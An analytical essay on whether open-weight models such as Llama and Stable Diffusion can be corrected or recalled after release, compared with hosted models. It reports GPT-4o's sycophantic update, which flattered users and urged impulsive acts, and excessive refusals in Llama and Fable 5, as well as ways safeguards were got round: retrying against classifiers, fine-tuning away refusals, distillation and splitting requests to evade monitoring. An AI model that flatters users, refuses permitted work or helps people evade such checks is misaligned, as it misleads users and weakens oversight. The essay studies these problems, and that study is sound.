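Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the four models scored about 63, 69, 84 and 87%. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, Llama 2 scored about 30%, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 about 81% and the largest model 89%. These comparisons are a little unfair, because the Llama 3 models had extra training for conversation and the older models tested did not. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scores also come from the July version, which Meta had improved using its largest model. Even so, the biggest jump in ability probably came between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

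Smaller models also improved between releases. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, slightly fewer than the largest Llama 2, and its July version scored about the same as that model on MMLU. Within a year, people could get roughly the same result on that test from a model about a ninth of the size, which many could run at home. For someone worried about misuse, that matters in addition to what the most powerful model can do.

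The time between releases also matters, because people need time to find problems and Meta needs time to act on them. Llama 2 had been public for nine months when Meta released Llama 3 in April. Only three months later, Meta released a model trained with six times as much compute. Meta was already training that model in April, so anything it learned from the April release came too late to change much of the initial training. It could still affect the safety training, the filters and the decision to publish.

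### How problems reached Meta

Meta had no usage logs from the copies that people ran themselves. Its access forms recorded who had asked for the weights, but not what they did with them.

Meta relied instead on people contacting it. Spisak told Sequoia Capital that longer prompts were among the things developers wanted most. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, texted him "all the time" to ask when the next model would come out and whether he could use it. Meta got requests and complaints this way, and its announcement of Llama 3 suggests that it worked on refusals partly in response to them.

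Researchers also study the weights and publish what they find. Spisak said Meta wanted universities and companies to attack its models "so we can improve". He compared this to Meta's experience with PyTorch, its open-source software for building AI systems. Outsiders published improvements week after week, and Meta could adopt them easily because it used the same software. A researcher who finds a way past Llama's safety training can likewise give Meta an example to train against.

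Press coverage and political pressure reached Meta's executives quickly, as happened with Galactica. But journalists mostly report failures that are easy to demonstrate, such as a hallucinated scientific paper. A gradual rise in competent phishing emails might never be traced to a particular model.

Meta also ran Llama 3 on its own servers in Meta AI, the assistant it had put into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Goldman mentions that the assistant's celebrity characters sometimes answered inappropriately, and that it had reportedly posted an unexpected comment in a Facebook group for parents. Meta could observe and correct such behaviour as any other host could, and Spisak said his team listened to the company's product teams. Some of what Meta learned between Llama releases may therefore have come from hosted deployment rather than from releasing the weights.

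Apart from Meta AI, these sources mostly report on people who want something from Meta or want to publish something. Developers will complain if their applications refuse innocent questions, but fraudsters won't report that their copies work well, which may be why excessive refusals are the best-documented fault that Meta corrected. Meta did have one way to look for fraudsters, since some of them presumably used its own social networks. In 2023 the senators asked what it had done to track LLaMA's use in fraud and spam there, one of the questions Meta seems not to have answered publicly.

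### Safety corrections and new features

Much of Meta's safety work addressed risks from features it had just added. Support for more languages required safety data in those languages, and longer prompts required a defence against many-shot jailbreaking. Llama Guard 3 had to cover web searches and code because the main model could now use them. This was responsible work, but it did more to keep new models from becoming less safe than to correct faults people had found in old ones.

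In *The Llama 4 Herd*, Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer requests than its predecessor and was more even-handed about political topics. Meta also introduced an automated tester that holds long conversations with a model and imitates a moderately skilled attacker. This method fits what testers had found in both 2023 and 2024, and Meta may well have adopted it because of those findings.

The record supports a modest version of the claim that iteration happens across the series of releases. Meta learned from its releases and made better models as a result, but most of the documented safety testing happened before release or on Meta's own servers. The table shows how each release scores on the five functions of the correction loop, with the last column covering what Meta carried into its next model.

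| Release | Small step | Observing use | Repairing released copies | Withdrawing the model | Carrying lessons forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | Not comparable, as a specialist model | Yes, but only for three days through the demo | No | Demo only | Yes: controlled access, and later a guide to responsible use |
| LLaMA | First in the series, and no more capable than the best closed models | Partly: outside research and the press | No | No: takedown requests reached websites but not torrents | Unclear: Meta added safety training but relaxed access, and didn't explain the leak's role |
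| Llama 2 | Yes: 1.5 times the compute | Partly: developers, researchers and the press | No: Meta promised newer versions | No | Yes: fewer false refusals and safety data in more languages |
| Llama 3 | No: 7.5 times the compute | Partly, with fuller observation inside Meta AI | No: newer versions of both sizes followed in July | No | Partly: the next model was already in training |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No: 6 times the compute | Partly, in the same ways as Llama 3 | No | No | Probably: fewer refusals and tests with longer conversations |

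## Whether corrections reach copies already downloaded

Meta never repaired copies of Llama that people had already downloaded. It published better models and left the old ones in circulation. A developer in that position can still give people a reason to replace their old copies or take the original off its download page, and a government can order it to do more. The best evidence on replacement and removal comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download, because its developers tried both.

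### Stable Diffusion 2.0

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), the New York company Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, which released the later versions. Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022, after filtering sexual images out of the training data. Fortune (2022) reported that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to stop people from making either images of children or pornographic images, since a model that can make both can combine them.

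Many users were angry. According to The Decoder, one moderator of an online community objected that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Version 2.0 also made it harder to draw celebrities or imitate named artists, so people had several reasons to keep version 1.5, many of them innocent. Mostaque replied that users could fine-tune version 2.0 on sexual images themselves. This meant that even people who upgraded could undo the correction.

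Many people stayed with the old version. *Stylebreeder* (2024) describes a collection of images made by 95,479 people, an average of about 72 images each. Version 1.5 accounted for 74.9% of the images, and all the version 1 models together for nearly 87%. The other 13.1% came from SDXL, a stronger model that Stability AI released in 2023. Version 2 isn't listed. These figures count images, not people, and users can only choose a version that their software offers, so the figures don't prove that each user compared 1.5 with 2.0 and preferred 1.5. Still, version 2.0 didn't replace 1.5 among these users.

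People had also built on version 1.5. *What Lurks Within* (2025) found that it was the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. A LoRA is a small set of adjustments that teaches a model a particular style or character. One made for version 1.5 generally doesn't work with version 2, so each new LoRA gave people another reason to keep using version 1.5.

Users did move eventually, when a newer model was better at what they wanted. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 shared image models whose makers advertised them for uses that major platforms prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. Of those with a known base model, about 36% belonged to a single family derived from SDXL, compared with 22% for Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 together. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it filters the training data of its later models, but people had fine-tuned SDXL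 to produce such content anyway. This weakens Hedlin's argument that new releases can spread new safeguards, because users can wait to switch until somebody has undone the new model's safeguards.

### How many people still download old Llamas

Meta's plan for correcting Llama was also to replace it. In the model card in Hugging Face's *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta calls the model "static" and promises future versions as it improves safety with community feedback.

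An upgrade that takes almost no effort is a good test of whether users will switch to a newer model. Meta released Llama 3 8B Instruct in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct three months later. The two are the same size, so a computer that can hold one can hold the other. The newer model accepts prompts about 16 times as long. It scored 72.6% on the HumanEval programming test, up from 60.4%, and 51.9% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, up from 29.1%. Yet in June 2026, almost two years after the newer model's release, Hugging Face still counted 1.03 million monthly downloads of the older one. It counted 713,000 for Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, but many users of the 8B model couldn't run Scout because it has 109 billion parameters.

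Downloads are a poor measure of users, though. In the same list, DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters, has 4.65 million monthly downloads. Millions of people can't be setting up machines to run a model that large every month. Most of those downloads probably come from automated tests, servers that repeatedly fetch the same files, and programs that request only part of the model.

The count can also be too low. A company that downloaded Llama 3 in 2024 and has run it ever since adds nothing to the figure for 2026, and neither does someone who got a copy from a friend. One download can serve a single hobbyist or an application with a million customers. So a million downloads a month is good evidence of continued demand for the old model from people or their software, but it doesn't show what share of its users have switched. It also doesn't show what people do with the model, which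 is what matters for safety.

### Taking a model off its download page

In December 2023, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of image links and captions that developers had used to train the Stable Diffusion series. The nonprofit behind the dataset took it down the day before the report came out (Fortune, 2023), but that had no effect on models already trained on it.

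Thiel, then a researcher at Stanford, wanted the old Stable Diffusion to disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet, PBS reported. This was a more modest and realistic aim than a recall. He suggested that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download".

Eight months later, in late August 2024, Runway removed the main page for version 1.5 from Hugging Face, where people had downloaded the model more than 6 million times in the previous month. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Safety researchers writing for IEEE Spectrum had just asked Hugging Face why it hosted the model, and thought their questions had prompted the removal. Hugging Face told them that it hadn't taken the model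 down itself. Civitai still offered the model, along with hundreds of others derived from it.

A community account had put the same model back on Hugging Face by 7 September, little more than a week later. In April 2025 Hugging Face counted 3.77 million monthly downloads of that copy. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) gives a similar figure, more than 3 million, compared with 1.1 million for Flux.1-Dev, a popular newer model. By November Hugging Face's count had fallen to 2.36 million.

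Monthly downloads fell by about 60% in the 15 months after Runway took down its page. Some of that decline must be due to the removal, since software that pointed to the old address stopped working. But downloads of the copy fell by 37% between April and November 2025, although nobody removed anything in that period, so a good part of the decline probably comes from the model's age.

The removal mostly inconvenienced people who hadn't heard about it. In July 2025 aki0327, a user of Hugging Face's forum, couldn't open Runway's page and thought the licence was the problem. Another user replied that the page was gone and gave the address of a copy. Somebody planning to commit a crime could have got the same answer, or might already have had the model. The child-safety organisation Thorn reported, in a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), that offenders had widely used version 1.5.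 In Thorn's sample, the share of AI-generated abuse images that looked photorealistic had risen from about 66% to 82.8%, so offenders were getting better results, whichever models they used by then.

Platforms could do more than Runway did. For example, Hugging Face could compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each banned file and refuse any upload that matches. This would catch exact copies, but people routinely round the weights to save space, which changes the hash. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that each language model with its safeguards removed had been repackaged by others 2.4 times on average, in compressed forms that remain available after the original is deleted. Platforms also differ in what they allow. Wang and colleagues found that 12% of the image models they studied were still available after the site that first hosted them had banned them.

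Removal still helps, because a teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may well give up after a few dead links. But the Stable Diffusion case suggests that a developer gets little of this benefit unless the download sites cooperate.

### Ordering a recall

A government could order the developer to do more. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask the provider to comply with its other duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can accept binding commitments to address the risk.

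Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start using these powers in August 2026.

Publishing a powerful model's weights doesn't exempt it from the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that. But Meta released it before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to make it comply.

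Under the Act, withdrawal aims to stop a product from reaching new customers, while recall aims to get it back from existing ones or have it taken out of service or disabled. These definitions were written for complete AI systems and are hard to apply to a downloaded model. Meta could comply with a withdrawal order by removing its files and asking other sites to do the same, but to carry out a recall it would have to find the copies already downloaded.

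Meta asks people for contact details before they download Llama, so it could write to some of them about a defect. The letter would probably reach many companies that would rather not run a defective model. But it wouldn't reach anyone who got the model from another site or gave a false name. The Commission also has little power over a private individual in Texas who has a copy.

Meta can also terminate the Llama 3.1 licence of a user who breaches it, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. The licence bans fraud, malware and the sexual exploitation of children, among much else, so a criminal would almost certainly be in breach. However, Meta has to know who the criminal is, and someone already breaking the law is unlikely to delete a file because a contract requires it. The licence also doesn't let Meta terminate the rights of a user who has complied with it because Meta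 has found a flaw in the model. The MIT licence, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.2, doesn't give the developer even this limited right to terminate.

### What export controls can still restrict

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad or give to foreigners. Once a model is on a public website, foreigners can download it, so a later ban on sending it to them achieves very little. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". These are places where a government can still stop something, such as a chip factory or a data centre.

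The most obvious way for a government to restrict the use of a model is to limit how many chips a foreign company can buy, which limits how many copies of a large model the company can run at once. Chip limits don't stop anyone from running a small model on an ordinary computer. Governments can also restrict companies that run models for others. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 took effect quickly because Anthropic ran them on servers it controlled. A similar order about published weights would be much harder to enforce, since the government would first have to find everyone who was running them.

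Some American politicians want to use this chokepoint against Chinese models. Lawfare describes a 2026 proposal to make companies liable for hosting them, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Such rules could reduce the number of American businesses using a Chinese model, whether or not the model was flawed, but they wouldn't remove copies already downloaded.

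Just Security raises a different objection to placing export controls on open models before release. Developers would have to check who each user was, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about domestic misuse. They wouldn't cover an American who uses an American model to defraud other Americans, because nothing is exported.

### Hosting companies

The best reply to all this is that a file on a hard drive isn't much use without a computer that can run it. In 16-bit form, each of a model's parameters takes up two bytes. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B therefore need

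405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes, or 810 GB.

An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than ten of them. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits halves the total to 405 GB, which fits on eight chips (640 GB) with some room for the user's text. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that even this setup costs about $200,000.

Because few people will spend that much to use a chatbot, many rent access from a hosting company. The host can replace the model with a corrected version, put a filter such as Llama Guard in front of it, or stop offering it. If ten companies handled most of a model's use, its developer could correct most of that use by contacting those ten. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues that policymakers should recognise that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

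This is a good argument about what hosts could do, but their record is less encouraging. In September 2025, a year after Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeepInfra still had a page offering it to customers. Another host, Featherless AI, lists 3,706 variants of a later Llama family in *Llama 3.2 Models*, at least one with "Uncensored" in its name. Hosts earn money by offering the models people ask for, and customers whose software depends on an old model will be annoyed to lose it.

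Hosts also compete with each other. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies and chooses among them by price and speed, listed several that still ran Llama 3.1 8B in May 2026. If one host dropped the model over a safety problem, OpenRouter could send the same requests to another, and the customer might not notice. The developer therefore needs nearly all the hosts to act, or a law that applies to all of them.

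### Two desktop computers

The hardware barrier is also getting lower. In October 2026 Meta said that Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, can run on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, which together have up to 1,024 GB of memory that the model can use.

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would take 1,632 GB and wouldn't fit in 1,024 GB. They have to average about 10 bits or less (1,024 × 8 ÷ 816), so Meta must be running the model in a compressed form. At 8 bits, the weights take 816 GB, which leaves about 200 GB for everything else.

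A model that fits in memory can still be too slow to use. To produce each token, the computer has to read the parameters involved, and the Mac Studio can read 1.2 TB per second. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each token. At 8 bits that means reading 42 GB, which takes about 0.035 seconds. If the two machines take turns, the model can therefore produce at most about 29 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

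Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, so although one Mac Studio could hold it in memory at 8 bits, it would produce at most three tokens a second. That is too slow for comfortable conversation but fast enough for work left running overnight. When Meta published the model in July 2024, the cost of running it gave hosting companies a good deal of influence over who used it. Two years later, a single desktop computer can run the same unchanged files.

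Two such computers are still expensive, and most people will keep renting access because it is easier. But a small business or a moderately well-funded criminal group could afford them. People who want to alter a model often need less hardware. 10a Labs found that 41% of the modified-model repositories it identified held models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a laptop.

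### Which users get the correction

How much a correction helps depends mostly on which users run their own copies. Suppose that 1,000 people use a flawed model, 900 of them through hosting companies, and that ten of the 1,000 want to do something harmful with it. If those ten use hosts at the same rate as everyone else, a fix at every host reaches nine of them. But if they prefer to work unobserved, perhaps only two use a host. The fix then still reaches 90% of all users, but only two of the ten it was meant for.

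The second case is more realistic for planned and serious crimes. The first may be more realistic for impulsive misuse, since people who act on impulse tend to use whatever is easiest. Corrections can therefore do a fair amount about casual abuse and the everyday flaws that users want fixed anyway, but little about a determined criminal who has a copy and can afford to run it.

Corrections also fail to reach people who would want them. A small company may have built a product on Llama 3 in 2024, or on somebody else's modified version of it, and never looked at the model again. Its developers may have moved on to other work, and nobody there reads Meta's announcements. Companies like this probably account for more of the million monthly downloads of Llama 3 8B Instruct than criminals do. Meta could reach some of them at little cost by writing to the addresses it has collected.

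## How far a hosted model can be corrected

Hosting a model does not guarantee that its developer will notice a serious fault, fix it and reach everyone affected, although critics of open weights take this for granted. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o within days, but its fix left part of the fault in place. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 only because the US government ordered it to.

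### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained immediately. One jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal and got a reply that the idea had potential.

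Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host adds to every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the faulty version had been live for about five days, and all users had it for four of those days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

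The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it and were more likely to come back every day. This trial was a small staged release, and it misled OpenAI because people like being flattered.

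The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the new version felt off, but OpenAI trusted its metrics and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could probably have caught this fault before release.

The rollback didn't remove the fault completely, either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman said the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The worst of the sycophancy lasted days, but a milder form remained for more than four months, until GPT-5, a less flattering model, became the default in August.

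During that time OpenAI could have searched conversations on its servers for signs of distress, but its investigators were looking for things like fraud and foreign influence operations. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody can attribute these cases to the April update alone, and some might have happened anyway. But they show that having the records helps little if nobody searches them for the right thing. OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

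Hosting also spread the mistake faster. OpenAI gave a faulty model to hundreds of millions of people in two days, and most of them hadn't asked for it. People running Llama at home get a new version only if they choose to download it.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few trusted organisations could use, but had much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Two days later, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had got Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) reports that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

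Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). They failed, and the company received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off access for everyone, not only the foreigners the order covered.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When it blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

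At a 1% failure rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once about 63% of the time if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help the attacker. A host can also notice repeated failures and close the account, but it can't do either once the attacker is running a downloaded model.

It isn't clear that the fault justified a shutdown. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same software flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has published the weights of other models. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an interest in the result. But if the result is right, the government removed a popular product while most of the ability that worried it remained available in other models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom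 Anthropic showed Amazon's findings, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with them.

Anthropic has since loosened some of Fable's safeguards. At launch, it blocked almost all biology questions because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It retrained the classifier in August, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology questions went to a weaker model as a result. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards with the next version, partly because Anthropic now let the model look for software flaws.

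A host can start with safeguards that are too strict and relax them as it learns, which may be one of the best arguments for hosting. A developer of open weights can't do this, since users can leave out the filter.

### What Anthropic found by monitoring

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of it would have been very hard to recognise from a single conversation. For example, one company ran a network of dating apps in which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude pretending to be a person. Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and investigators could see the fraud only when they looked at the whole operation.

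Anthropic also caught some operations early. A French advertising company used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake local news sites. Social media companies usually see such material only once it is circulating, but Anthropic could see people preparing it. It removed the account before the sites built a real audience. If the advertising company had run a model on its own computers, nobody could have done that.

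Other interventions came too late to undo what people had already gained. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, dividing the work between sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket and came back to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong, so the test apparently failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

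Banned users also return. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a service that let researchers in unsupported countries use Claude. Some were virologists doing work that could make a virus more dangerous. The operator returned within days under new identities, and also changed the service to send more permissive models the questions Claude would refuse. In another case, a political hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that identify a paying customer, so the hacker's activity was mixed in with that of the keys' owners. A Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build targeting software was also running a separate model on an internal network, which Anthropic's ban did not affect.

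Retiring a hosted model at least forces its users to switch, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 users have never had to do. Anthropic describes a bird flu researcher who used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, because the safeguards on stronger models blocked the work. When Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 4, the researcher switched to Haiku 4.5, another weak model, and continued the research.

Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and it can't count the misuse it missed. How much misuse it can detect also depends on how much monitoring customers will accept. It required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could investigate attacks, and it admitted that this requirement was costly. After complaints, it let eligible businesses use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until it could offer a system that monitors for misuse while customers store the data themselves. In the virology case,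 the service had used a no-retention arrangement to hide what its users were doing.

### Copying a model through its answers

A host can stop people from using its model, but it can't take back the answers the model has already given. Other developers can send the model a large number of questions, record its answers and sometimes its reasoning, and train a second model to imitate them. Developers often use this process, called distillation, legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of doing it covertly with Claude.

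The largest operation Anthropic attributes to one company, Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the operation generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to help train three generations of its Qwen models.

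Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, copies abilities without copying the safeguards around them. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If another developer distills a hosted model and publishes the new model's weights, nobody can recall the abilities that were copied.

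This may have happened with GLM-5.3, the open-weight model whose hacking abilities surprised its makers. Anthropic reports that before the release, Z.ai ran a distillation campaign to copy the hacking abilities of American models. Z.ai tried Fable 5 first and gave up because the safeguards got in the way. It then turned to another American company's best model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it doesn't show how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from this campaign. But if its account is accurate, the main effect of Fable 5's good safeguards was that Z.ai copied a different hosted model instead.

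A distilled model is usually an imperfect copy, but somebody who stole the weights would have the original, and the developer would be in the same position as Meta after the LLaMA leak. It might even be worse off, because a government that stole a model would probably keep quiet, and the developer might go on believing it could still withdraw the model. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft. The nearest case in Anthropic's report is a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The group wanted to use the model and apparently wasn't after the weights, but its interest suggests that there would be buyers for them.

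### Users who want the old model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also tried to retire GPT-4o. Many users had become attached to the older model and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, but some users stayed with GPT-4o because of the warmth that OpenAI had tried to reduce.

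OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after its first attempt. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could be about 100,000 people. Some of them didn't want to lose a companion and also used distillation. They tried to train a replacement on their own computers with the help of GPT-4o itself, which was still available through the API.

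Businesses get more protection than the companions' owners did. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. These terms are reasonable for a company that has built software on a model, but they mean a host ordinarily leaves an outdated model running for months after deciding to replace it.

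### Who decides to use the switch

A hosted model can be corrected only if the company running it is willing to do so. OpenAI launched the April update despite a warning from its own staff. In October 2025, after OpenAI had made ChatGPT safer, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company with that goal will find it hard to keep removing a quality that brings people back.

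Anthropic thought the fault in Fable 5 was minor, so it didn't want to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access itself. Anthropic may have been right about the fault but unwise to refuse, since a short voluntary pause would probably have harmed it less than being offline for 19 days.

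The government's role is more troubling. Its letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. Instead, officials cut off customers in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees one Friday evening. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would now be afraid to defy the White House.

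Defenders of open weights can fairly cite this as an example of what they fear. Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power rests partly on the danger of leaving powerful AI in a few hands, and here one letter was enough to withdraw a leading model worldwide. A government could use the same power against a model that was merely inconvenient, and only people with their own copies would be sure of keeping it. However, hosting also allowed the government to reverse its decision after 19 days, which limited the harm if the shutdown was a mistake.

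### Kind or degree

As long as a hosted model's weights stay secret, its developer can end all use of the model itself. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in under five hours, even though some people badly wanted to keep using it. Nobody could do the same with Stable Diffusion 1.5, because its weights are public.

Across a series of models, hosting and open-weight release differ in degree, because a developer may fail to keep hosted weights secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each hosted model has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen before its developer retires it. Over ten models, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. On average, though, only one of the ten would be beyond recall, compared with all ten if the developer had published them.

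The effect of withdrawing a model also depends on the fault. GPT-4o's flattery was specific to that model, and 99.9% of users had already moved on by the time OpenAI retired it. A dangerous ability is harder to withdraw because other developers can reproduce it, with or without distillation. A host that switches off a model because it is too good at hacking may gain only the few months by which open models trail closed ones. People can use that time to repair vulnerable software, but then someone else may publish a model with the same ability.

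## Whether tests and built-in safeguards can replace recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to judge the model correctly before release, and afterwards it can rely only on safeguards built into the weights. It therefore needs to know the worst that people could do with the model, including by retraining it or by using it years later with better tools.

No test measures that directly, because someone else may get further than the testers did. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The best a developer can do is test at least as hard as a serious attacker would and leave a margin for what its testers missed.

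### Two experiments on Llama 3.1 405B

An uplift study compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model. Meta ran two on Llama 3. In one, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet. Others also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts scored the plans, and Meta found no significant difference between the groups, either overall or for the 405-billion-parameter model alone. Meta judged that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger from biological or chemical weapons.

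The other study, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), tested whether Llama 3.1 405B helped people hack. The 62 volunteers were Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half technical staff without that background. Each spent an hour on a practice target with a search engine, then an hour on a different target with a search engine and the model. Meta recorded how far they got, from exploring the network to gaining greater privileges on it, and how long each stage took. It again found that the model gave no significant help.

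Both studies measured what people could do, which matters more than a model's quiz score. But a statistically insignificant result doesn't mean the model gave no help. A study that measures 31 novices twice has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about half a standard deviation (2.8 ÷ √31) at the usual 5% significance level, where the standard deviation measures how much the change varies from person to person. Meta could easily have missed a smaller but still useful effect. Everyone in the hacking study also used the model second, so practice may have made Llama look more useful than it was, or tiredness may have made it look less useful.

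People may also get more help from several models than from one. Participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) could use several models together over longer sessions, and they recorded their best answer at regular intervals so that the researchers could see when the models stopped helping. This is closer to how a real novice would work, but less useful to a developer that wants to know how much its own model would add.

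The larger problem is that Meta gave its volunteers Llama as Meta had trained it. An attacker with the weights can train it further.

### Training gpt-oss to do harm

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model further as an attacker might, using its own best training methods. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and criticise earlier reports on open models, including Meta's on Llama 3, for measuring how often the released version refuses unsafe requests. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could not build a model like gpt-oss but could train it further.

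The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

One of the biology tests consists of long written questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts. Testing only the released model would therefore have shown almost nothing about what the weights could do.

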